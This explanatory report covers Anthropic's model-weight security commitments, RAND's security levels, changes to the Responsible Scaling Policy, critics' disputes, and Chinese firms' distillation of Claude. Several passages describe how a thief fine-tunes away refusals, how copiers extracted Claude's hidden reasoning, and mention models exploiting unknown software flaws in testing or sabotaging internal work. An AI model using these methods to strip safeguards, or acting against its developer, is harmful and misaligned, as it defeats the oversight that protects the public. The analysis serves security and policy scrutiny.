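# Anthropic on Model Weight Security and the China Threat

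## What model weight security means, and how Anthropic protects its models

Model weight security means protecting a trained AI model's weights, its numerical parameters, from theft. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude language models, has published commitments on the subject since September 2023, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, names China as the most capable of the likely thieves. However, the security standard that Anthropic put into effect in May 2025 covers criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not states that specifically target the company.

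### What a stolen copy gives the thief

A language model produces text through a very long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers in that calculation that training adjusts, and they hold nearly everything the model has learned. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research institute RAND (2024) said a company should guard the weights first because they are the product of every expensive step, including the data, the computing and the unpublished methods. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights pays none of those costs but still needs the architecture (the layout of the calculation), and may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights. The thief also needs chips to run the model, at a cost RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens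 (words or pieces of words).

A thief who steals a model's weights can get around the developer's safeguards. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse dangerous requests, runs separate classifier models that read prompts and answers and block some of them, and monitors use for signs of abuse. The classifiers and monitoring run on systems Anthropic controls, so they do not apply to a stolen copy. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but a thief can remove them with a little further training, known as fine-tuning. Anthropic (2023) judged that this would almost certainly be possible for less than 1% of the original training cost. No one can recall or patch a stolen copy. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly.

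Anthropic worries most about weapons. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that most of the ways a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon involve slow processes and repeated exchanges. A single leaked answer matters less than a long collaboration, which a thief can get from a stolen model running unmonitored on their own machines.

A company can lose its lead in two other ways, which require different defences. One is the loss of algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for training or running models more efficiently. In a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observed that such knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, so there is no single file to lock up. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal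 some of it. A rival who obtains a secret still has to gather data and chips and train a model.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Without entering the developer's systems, the copier sends large numbers of questions through ordinary accounts and trains on the answers. This gives the new model some of the stronger model's abilities without its weights. Detecting distillation requires monitoring customers' queries, which is separate from securing stored weights. Anthropic included monitoring for distillation in its baseline security commitments in 2023. It removed this commitment in October 2024, saying that the models under baseline protection had not yet reached potentially harmful thresholds.

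### RAND's five security levels

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it, so RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest kind of operation that a system at each level can likely defeat. The levels are cumulative.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, standard commercial security tools |
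| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept on servers only, hardware security keys, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Few central copies, several people to approve access, decoy systems |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level cyber units, which can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on output rate, isolated storage, four independent layers of defence |
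| SL5 | The handful of top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

RAND built the scale from interviews with security and AI specialists and from a list of 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top state's best effort. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of detailed requirements, followed in 2026.

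### The rule that links a model's abilities to its protection

Anthropic uses its own scale, set out in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. The company defines catastrophic risks as disasters on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy borrows the idea of biosafety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) was the baseline for every Claude model until May 2025, and ASL-3 is the next level up.

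The central rule was conditional. If a model reached a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability, then Anthropic had to apply a stated standard of protection. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training, or delay release, whenever its models outran its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of the text, was in force when the company first activated ASL-3, and it set these pairs:

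- A model that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons requires both ASL-3 standards. One governs security, and the other governs deployment, meaning safeguards on use.
- A model that can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher requires the ASL-3 security standard.
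- A model that can substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state was expected to require ASL-4.
- A model that can dramatically speed up AI progress itself requires at least ASL-4 security.

Anthropic described ASL-4 security as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. The policy thus put off that protection until models became more dangerous than those ASL-3 covered.

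Anthropic tested models without their refusal training because it assumed a thief would remove it. Unless Anthropic could make the case that a model fell well short of a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. If it lacked the required security, it could use a stopgap, such as moving the weights to an isolated network that met the standard. Failing that, it had to delete the weights. It also had to hold off training any model of equal or greater ability until the standard was in place. These rules lasted until February 2026, when Anthropic published what it called a comprehensive rewrite.

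### How the ASL-3 security promise changed between 2023 and 2024

The first version of the policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It committed Anthropic to hardening its security until non-state attackers were "unlikely to be able to steal model weights" and states could not steal them "without significant expense". An appendix listed measures drawn from RAND's work in progress. Software builds would carry cryptographic signatures. Staff would use the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them, and access would require more than one person. Employees' machines would run only approved software. Anthropic would also sweep its offices for intrusions and keep a, permanent in-house team to attack its defences as a test. It also promised to share knowledge of training techniques only with those who needed it, to protect algorithmic secrets.

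Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 15 October 2024, changed the target, requiring the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Four criteria replaced the appendix: a systematic account of the threats, alignment with recognised security frameworks, plans for audits, and equivalent protection wherever a partner hosts the models. Under the second criterion, Anthropic still named kinds of measures it expected to use, along with a staffing level. In the changelog, Anthropic called the new requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" and gave flexibility as the reason.

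There is a fair case for the change. A fixed list ages quickly, and RAND warned that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organisation's actual security needs. But RAND also warned that a company can follow an overly flexible framework and still be insecure. An outsider can ask whether staff are able to download the weights directly, but it is much harder to check whether a company is "highly protected". Under the RSP, the chief executive and a designated officer made that decision.

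The intended level of protection also changed, which the word "flexible" does not capture. In 2023, Anthropic promised only to make theft expensive for states. The 2024 standard excluded states that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic also moved the need-to-know rule for training techniques from the ASL-3 security standard to an accompanying list of plans that it described as non-binding.

### The activation of May 2025

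On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied the ASL-3 standards for the first time, although it had not determined that the model crossed the weapons threshold. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, improved more modestly and did not come near the threshold.

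Anthropic called its use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 precautionary and kept the option of returning the model to ASL-2 if further tests cleared it. But according to its announcement, the policy required the higher standard both for models over a threshold and for models the company had not yet shown to be well below one. Opus 4 was in the second group at release. Anthropic decided on the upgrade before it finished testing, partly to practise, but the policy would have required ASL-3 anyway for a model it could not clear.

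The standard covered politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It also covered "basic insiders", whom Anthropic defined as insiders with no permanent or temporary access to systems that process model weights.

The standard did not cover states that target Anthropic in particular, whether by new methods of attack or by recruiting staff. It also excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, which can build new attacks on software flaws that nobody has yet reported. Finally, it excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have standing access to the systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. Anthropic had narrowed the insider coverage in this way eight days before it activated the standard. The standard therefore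 covers fewer insiders than RAND's SL3, which is meant to hold against disgruntled employees without any such exception.

Anthropic justified leaving out the states and the ten groups by saying it expected further testing to confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". This is somewhat persuasive for weapons, because a state with its own laboratories and weapons scientists learns little from a model whose danger lies in helping people with an undergraduate degree. But the argument holds only if the state does not pass its copy on, or lose it, to someone weaker. It also does not cover a state that wants the model for its commercial value, for cyber operations or to speed up its own AI research.

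### The controls

Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls and described a handful of them. They address six routes of attack: compromising employees' devices, tampering with the supply chain of outside software and equipment, physically breaking in, attacking cloud systems, turning limited access into full access, and removing the data.

Anthropic protects access to its model weights with two-party control. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a written or spoken justification, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. One stolen account is no longer enough to reach the weights, though two people acting together still could. The control also constrains sophisticated insiders, whom the standard does not cover.

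Anthropic uses allowlisting on company devices, which means that only programs on an approved list can run. This blocks unfamiliar malware by default, though Anthropic claimed protection only against "less sophisticated malware." Each change to the code that handles weights and security systems must carry a cryptographic signature that ties it to its author. Some changes need extra reviewers, and named teams own the critical parts of the code. Claude helps review routine changes.

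Security and security-adjacent staff made up 5.2% of Anthropic's employees at the time, near the bottom of the roughly 5 to 10% range its policy expected. All of this comes from Anthropic's own description. Outside auditors had examined an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements. The company listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining work, but did not disclose how many exceptions there were.

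### Why slow connections protect large files

Anthropic considered its most unusual control to be a limit on egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the systems where weights are kept. Because model weights are so large, a low enough limit would force a thief who has already broken in to spend so long removing them that someone should notice and cut the connection. Anthropic did not publish the rate it permits. In May 2025 it called its limits preliminary and said it expected them to become low enough "over time".

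Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes. The weights then occupy 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the time needed to remove them is that number of bits divided by the permitted rate. The second column shows the time needed to remove a one-kilobyte secret, about the length of a short piece of code.

| Assumed outbound limit | Time for 2 terabytes of weights | Time for a 1-kilobyte secret |
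|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | about 4.4 hours | 0.008 milliseconds |
| 10 megabits per second | about 18.5 days | 0.8 milliseconds |

A thief could finish overnight at the faster rate. The slower rate would give defenders more than two weeks, or under five days if the thief first compressed the weights to half a byte per parameter. The limit gives defenders more time, but how much that helps depends on their monitoring.

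RAND's specialists disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and put little burden on legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and did those users severe harm. The first group may be hopeful because a model's ordinary output is text, which needs little bandwidth. At an assumed four bytes per token, 10 megabits per second carries about 300,000 tokens every second. Other traffic is harder to limit. Researchers move large files, and a company that serves customers from several data centres has to send whole copies of the weights between them, so every such transfer needs an exception that an attacker might exploit. RAND placed output limits at SL4 and wanted them enforced in hardware, so that an intruder who controls the software cannot simply switch them off.

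No workable bandwidth limit can stop the theft of the one-kilobyte secret, which takes less than a millisecond to send at either rate and which an engineer could just as easily memorise. Such a limit doesn't prevent distillation either, because the copier collects answers that the company intends to send out. For algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation the central defence, so that fewer people know the whole of any method and teams share less with each other. At the higher security levels, this means isolated facilities and limits on remote work and travel, which burden a research company far more than a slow connection does.

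## Whether Anthropic has kept its security commitments

No outsider has proved that Anthropic broke a security rule that was in force, although one such accusation is still in dispute. Anthropic has loosened several rules before they took effect, in one case eight days beforehand. It has also kept a standard that rests on an assumption about attackers that AI is making less true.

Critics need different evidence to show that Anthropic broke a commitment, that it changed one in advance, or that one has become outdated. To show a breach, a critic has to know what Anthropic was doing on a given date, and the company keeps most of that secret. A change made in advance is easy to show because Anthropic publishes every version of its policy, so the dispute is about whether the reasons were good and whether people had relied on the old text. An outdated rule involves no misconduct, because the same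 requirements give less protection as attackers improve.

Anthropic has admitted some minor breaches of its commitments, none of them related to theft. In October 2024 it reported four lapses in how it tested its models, including a round of tests that it finished three days late.

### The insider exclusion of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change a minor revision and gave its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). It argued that the weapons danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting that defeats the safeguards on almost any request)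 is a likelier cause of that than theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights, so covering them would hardly change the risk. With a model that can automate junior research, Anthropic worried mainly about the model sabotaging work inside the company, which requires no theft.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected the day after the activation. He doubted that the change was small, because Anthropic had not explained which systems "process model weights" or how many staff could access them. If most technical staff could, the exclusion might also weaken protection against criminals, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. He also thought Anthropic had considered too few motives for theft. Someone might steal a model for its commercial value and then let it spread, and a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research.

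Greenblatt also suspected that the protections Anthropic had ready met the new standard but not the old one, in which case the company may have been in breach for a time before 14 May. But he also listed innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up. The dates show that the change came late, but Anthropic gave no reason for the timing in its changelog, so the breach remains a suspicion.

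Greenblatt found the lower bar defensible for the weapons threshold but much harder to defend for research, and he was probably right. Under version 2.2, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher would need only ASL-3 security until it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. That leaves models across a wide range of ability exposed to anyone with access to the right systems.

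### The promise to define ASL-4

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that the next set of rules would be settled before it had a finished model that needed them. On the day Claude Opus 4 came out under ASL-3, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had not defined ASL-4.

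Anthropic had dropped the promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, saying that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at will, saying that the board has to approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to hold the company to account. Lovely later corrected the article to add that Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy linked from its version history, though not on the history page itself, so "quietly" was only partly fair.

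An Anthropic employee responded to the criticism by saying that the policy did define higher thresholds, and that the company had tested Opus 4 and ruled out that it had reached them. This is a good answer on dangerous abilities, but the 2023 promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests fixed in advance to show that a model is getting close to a threshold. Anthropic had also still not specified the ASL-4 safeguards, which version 2.2 left for "a future update" that never came. Williams and Freund observed in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an assessment on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic removed the ASL-4 standards without ever having clearly defined them.

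It is uncertain whether Anthropic changed this rule before it applied. The original promise had to be met before the company trained an ASL-3 model, not before it released one. Opus 4 came out 52 days after Anthropic dropped the promise, so training may well have started while the promise stood. But Anthropic may not have known at that stage that the model would need ASL-3.

### Whether cloud companies' staff count as insiders

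Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made the most direct accusation of a breach on 18 November 2025, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. The ASL-3 standard covers "corporate espionage teams", and Habryka (2025) argued that this must include any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which own the data centres where Anthropic's models run. He thought that if a senior executive at one of these companies decided to take the weights, Anthropic could not be highly protected, because the company controls the machines.

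Two people at Anthropic answered him. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models, and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy, replied that the scenario was out of scope. He counted anyone with authorised access as an insider, whoever employed them, citing a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft.

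The wording of version 2.2 supports Habryka's reading. Anthropic attached its footnote on insiders to the words "internal employees", and separately required models hosted by a partner to meet the same criteria. The changelog also poses a problem for Karnofsky, because Anthropic justified the exclusion by the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model. If the exclusion also covers employees at three of the world's largest companies, that number may not be small. Habryka put it at 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed this and thought there were fewer outsiders with authorised access than insiders at Anthropic.

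Still, the footnote defines insiders by their access and doesn't mention who employs them, so Karnofsky's reading is possible. Habryka conceded that it was "not wholly inconsistent". He also did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless, and gave about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider such an attempt worth the risk within a year. He wanted a clear exception for cloud companies, and Karnofsky said he would push for clarification in the next version. In that version's thresholds table, Anthropic did not define "insiders", but it referred to "employees and other insiders", which fits the broader meaning.

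### How protection against states became a recommendation

The largest change came on 24 February 2026. Under version 2.2, models that reached the higher capability thresholds were to get ASL-4 security, meaning protection against theft by states. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) moved this protection into a column of recommendations for the whole industry and described it as "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic itself now promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to fund research into far stronger security. It also dropped its general commitment to pause when its safeguards fall short.

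The old commitment was never as firm as it looked. In a 2024 footnote, Anthropic considered what it might do if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If that put the world at serious risk, Anthropic reasoned, its own models would add little to the danger, and "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Williams and Freund traced the clause back to 2023, when it applied only in an "extreme emergency". The 2024 wording still applied only if a rival moved first, and it required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Under version 3.0 Anthropic can cross a threshold first, and the company admitted that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

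That situation is a collective action problem, because the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argued that if the careful developers stop while the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. As a further reason, Williams and Freund reported that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could bring very high costs or even a pause.

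The collective-action argument works better for pausing than for guarding weights. If several companies hold equally dangerous models, a state will probably steal from the one with the weakest defences, so the world gains little from Anthropic having the strongest. But if Anthropic is clearly ahead, its weights are the ones to steal, and good security helps regardless of what its rivals do. Version 3.0 partly covers the case where Anthropic is ahead. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model that can automate top-tier research, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

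Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first and then warmed to it. They preferred honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep, and they noted that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place. But they complained that Anthropic largely grades its own progress, that other companies may use the change as an excuse, and that a company that believes in the collective-action problem ought to push harder for regulation than Anthropic does.

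Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He credited the company with announcing the change before it needed it, but held that it had broken promises on which people had based important decisions. His main evidence came from Habryka, who said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some had said they were ready to pause if they could not withstand state-backed hackers. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted the company held accountable for breaking its promise. Sam Bowman of Anthropic replied that the company had misjudged how far policy and coordination would have come by 2026, and that the new commitments still carried some weight.

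In a follow-up post of the same title (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that the promises about competitors leave out the case he considered most likely, a close race against a strong rival with weaker safeguards.

None of this broke a rule in force, because Anthropic had not found that any model crossed the thresholds for state-level protection. Nor was Anthropic avoiding a requirement that was about to apply. Two weeks earlier it had reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could automate entry-level research, but that threshold required only the ASL-3 security it already had. Anthropic's conduct does undermine the assurances its staff gave in conversation, which were firmer than the written policy.

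Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company remains free to pause whenever it chooses, and version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, still only recommended SL4.

Anthropic used that freedom on 30 November 2026. The Associated Press's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) described a delay of at least six weeks in training. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, instead described a pause in general release. Johnson added that Amodei might extend the delay if he was disappointed with progress on safety and security by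 January. According to Johnson, the purpose was to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, which is different from preventing theft of model weights. Even so, the delay counts against the view that Anthropic would never hold back without a binding rule. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at real cost, though a six-week delay is only a modest test of that.

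### Whether only ten groups can still mount new attacks

One of the ASL-3 exclusions depends on the number of non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build attacks on unreported flaws, which is roughly ten. Finding such flaws used to take rare skill. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that an Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, could identify severe software vulnerabilities automatically. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI models exploited a previously unknown flaw during testing.

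Read literally, the exclusion applies only to groups with both the skill and state-level resources. The standard therefore still covers a criminal gang that gets the skill from an AI model, and Anthropic has to be highly protected against new kinds of attack from far more than ten groups. If the company instead excludes every group with the skill, the standard covers fewer attackers each year even though its wording stays the same. Version 2.2 gave Anthropic a way to deal with this by requiring it to plan for revising its assessment of the threats. The threshold tables in versions 3.0 and 3.4 give no new count.

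The count is probably out of date, but that does not mean the weights have become easy to steal. An intruder may use an unknown flaw to get into one system, but two-party control and bandwidth limits are meant to stop someone who is already inside. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair flaws first. It is odd, though, that Anthropic dropped cyber operations from the abilities its policy tracks during this period, and it gave no explanation in version 3.0. Williams and Freund guessed that the company no longer expects catastrophic harm from cyber operations, and Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI and Google still treat them as a key threat.

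### What Anthropic has published about its security since

With version 3.0, Anthropic began to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". Mowshowitz listed several that relate to theft. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to fully automate the investigation of attacks and to move towards logging all critical development work and using AI to check the logs. Its target date for a broad security upgrade is 1 July 2027. But the company thinks AI able to automate research could arrive as early as the start of 2027, so the upgrade may come after the models that most need protection.

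Anthropic has met some goals early. In April 2026 it reported that it had launched its "moonshot" security research projects, though the goal was only to start them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met a red-teaming goal on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule. That work concerned jailbreaks of the weapons classifiers and did not affect the security of stored weights.

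The Risk Reports, which Anthropic promises every three to six months, add little on theft. The first, in February 2026, counted weight security among the safeguards against weapons misuse. Mowshowitz noted that nobody had reported a serious attempt to steal the weights, but this did not much reassure him, because a successful thief might keep quiet. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a chapter on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. In that chapter, weight security takes up less than a page of an appendix, alongside other measures for blocking harmful actions by the company's own models. The evaluator METR reviewed the chapter in October, but because the chapter is about misalignment, the review is not an assessment of Anthropic's defences against thieves.

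Anthropic also had a security failure in March 2026, when the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, leaked. The ASL-3 standard protects model weights, and nobody has reported that the leak exposed any, so it does not show a breach of that standard.

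## Why Anthropic names China as the main threat

Amodei argues that Chinese actors are taking American AI secrets, and that advanced AI could give an authoritarian state lasting military superiority or the means for much deeper repression. He thinks China's biggest shortage is advanced chips, so security and export controls (government limits on selling those chips and the machines that make them) can preserve an American lead worth having. Anthropic has published detailed evidence that Chinese companies copy its models' abilities through distillation, but much less evidence of outright theft. The argument for the lead has also weakened since early 2025, because Amodei now thinks distillation can cut it to a few months.

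### Espionage and distillation

Amodei made the espionage claim in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. In CFR's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he asserted that China has a record of large-scale industrial espionage and that the industry has "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal these secrets, but said only that "they may be succeeding". He did not name a specific case or culprit.

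There is also no known theft of Anthropic's weights to support the claim, and Mowshowitz noted that not even a serious attempt had been reported. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), does not list weight theft among its seven subjects, but it covers misuse of Claude, so a break-in might not appear there anyway.

The evidence on distillation is much better. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It made these attributions by matching internet addresses, payment methods and request data, and in Moonshot's case the data matched the public profiles of senior staff.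 When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

By September the number of accused companies had risen to seven. Anthropic gave totals for five of them, but the totals cover periods of different lengths, so the last column shows the average per day.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
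|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

The other two companies used middlemen. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models, probably to collect the exchanges. For Alibaba, Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported on a letter in which Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. This earlier figure overlaps with the one in the table.

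The copiers most wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps it writes before an answer, because a model learns more from the steps than from the answer. Customers receive only a summary of this reasoning, along with a coded reference that lets Anthropic's systems find the full version later. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, then used the transcripts to train its Qwen models.

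The totals measure how much the companies used Claude, not how much their models learned. Over one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. They kept at least some of these exchanges for training.

Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times covered the June accusation. The article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who attributed the accusation to "technological hegemony anxiety" and pointed out that distillation is common throughout the industry. Anthropic agrees that it is common, but Tian's point does not address its complaint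 about fake accounts, stolen payment cards and access from a country where it does not sell Claude.

It is harder to judge how much distillation explains China's progress. Anthropic claimed in February that recent Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. But in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei had credited DeepSeek with "genuine and impressive innovations" in engineering and took no position on whether it had distilled Western models. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) likewise pointed to Chinese engineers' skill at getting more out of limited computing power. DeepSeek, whose models had alarmed Washington more than any other Chinese company's, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges in the February count.

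Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, so the campaigns were probably large enough to matter. Measuring their effect would require comparing a Chinese model trained on Claude's answers with the same model trained without them, which outsiders cannot do. Anthropic dropped its commitment to monitor for distillation in October 2024, sixteen months before it first publicly reported these campaigns, though it must have been monitoring by the time it detected them.

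### Military power and repression

In a July 2026 Anthropic post on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, Amodei named two dangers. His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for "permanent military superiority" or to repress its own people. He called the Chinese Communist Party "clearly the most capable threat", though not the only one. His second worry is that powerful models from any country will be misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or will not behave as intended. He thinks the first danger does not depend on whether China publishes its models, because the most dangerous model might be trained in secret and given only to the army and the security ministry.

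The military argument starts from what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system as able as the best human experts, working at once. In the January 2025 essay, he argued that equality between the United States and China would not be stable, because China could put more of its talent and money into military uses and already has a large industrial base. If only the United States and its allies had such systems, they might use them to build better ones and turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. China could presumably do the same if it got ahead.

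The argument depends on whether a lead compounds in this way, and Amodei wrote that it was unclear whether an American monopoly would last. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, he said that a lead of more than two years was not feasible. Superiority could therefore become permanent only if two years or less were enough for a decisive step. He has described how that could happen, but his account is a forecast with no past case to check it against.

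The evidence on repression is more direct, and Anthropic came across some of it by accident. Moonshot passed Claude requests from a user whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military. This user had loaded footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and wanted to know whether that person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek passed on work from engineers building a police tool to check people's movements against police records. These few cases show ordinary surveillance becoming easier, which is far short of the total control Amodei fears. But they also show that people working for the Chinese state already want to use AI for surveillance.

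The London law firm Mishcon de Reya objected in July 2026 that Anthropic sells its models to the American government and for defence. The firm said Anthropic's argument is therefore about the wrong state having the capability, which "may well be correct as US policy but it is not a safety argument". This description is fair, since Amodei told ChinaTalk that his concern was with authoritarian government and that his view would be "completely different" if China had liberalised. That is a political judgement, and readers who trust Washington less than he does will find the case weaker. However, Amodei also called for legal limits on AI-powered surveillance, alongside strict export controls, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), according to a published abstract.

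### Why chips come first

Amodei concluded that chips still mattered a lot after DeepSeek released its cheap and capable models, though many people concluded the opposite in January 2025. Better methods lower the cost of a given level of ability, but companies respond by spending more, because a smarter model is worth more. At CFR he estimated that the cost falls about fourfold a year while spending rises about tenfold.

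Multiplying those figures shows why he cares so much about chips. If a company spends ten times as much as it did a year earlier, and its training is four times as efficient, it has 40 times as much effective computing. A company with the same methods but no additional chips has four times as much, so the ratio between them grows tenfold in a year. This assumes that controls hold the second company's chips constant, which they don't fully do. China makes some chips of its own, and Amodei himself described smuggling as "rampant" in July 2026.

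Amodei argued that a government can't stop $1 billion worth of chip smuggling but can probably stop $100 billion worth, and that the most advanced systems would need millions of chips. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion. Some were probably smuggled. Others were H800s, which Nvidia designed to fit the 2022 limits by slowing the connections between chips, and which the US government banned in 2023. The rest were H20s, which were still legal. Amodei wanted those banned too because they are good at running models, though poor at training them.

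Amodei also did not expect China's own chips to fill the gap soon. In an op-ed quoted in his January 2025 essay, he and a co-author judged Huawei's best chips substantially less capable than Nvidia's leading one, and thought China might be unable to make enough of them to keep pace with demand. They noted that no sizeable cluster of these chips existed outside China, which suggested that the country was struggling to meet its own needs. This evidence is indirect and reflects the situation in early 2025.

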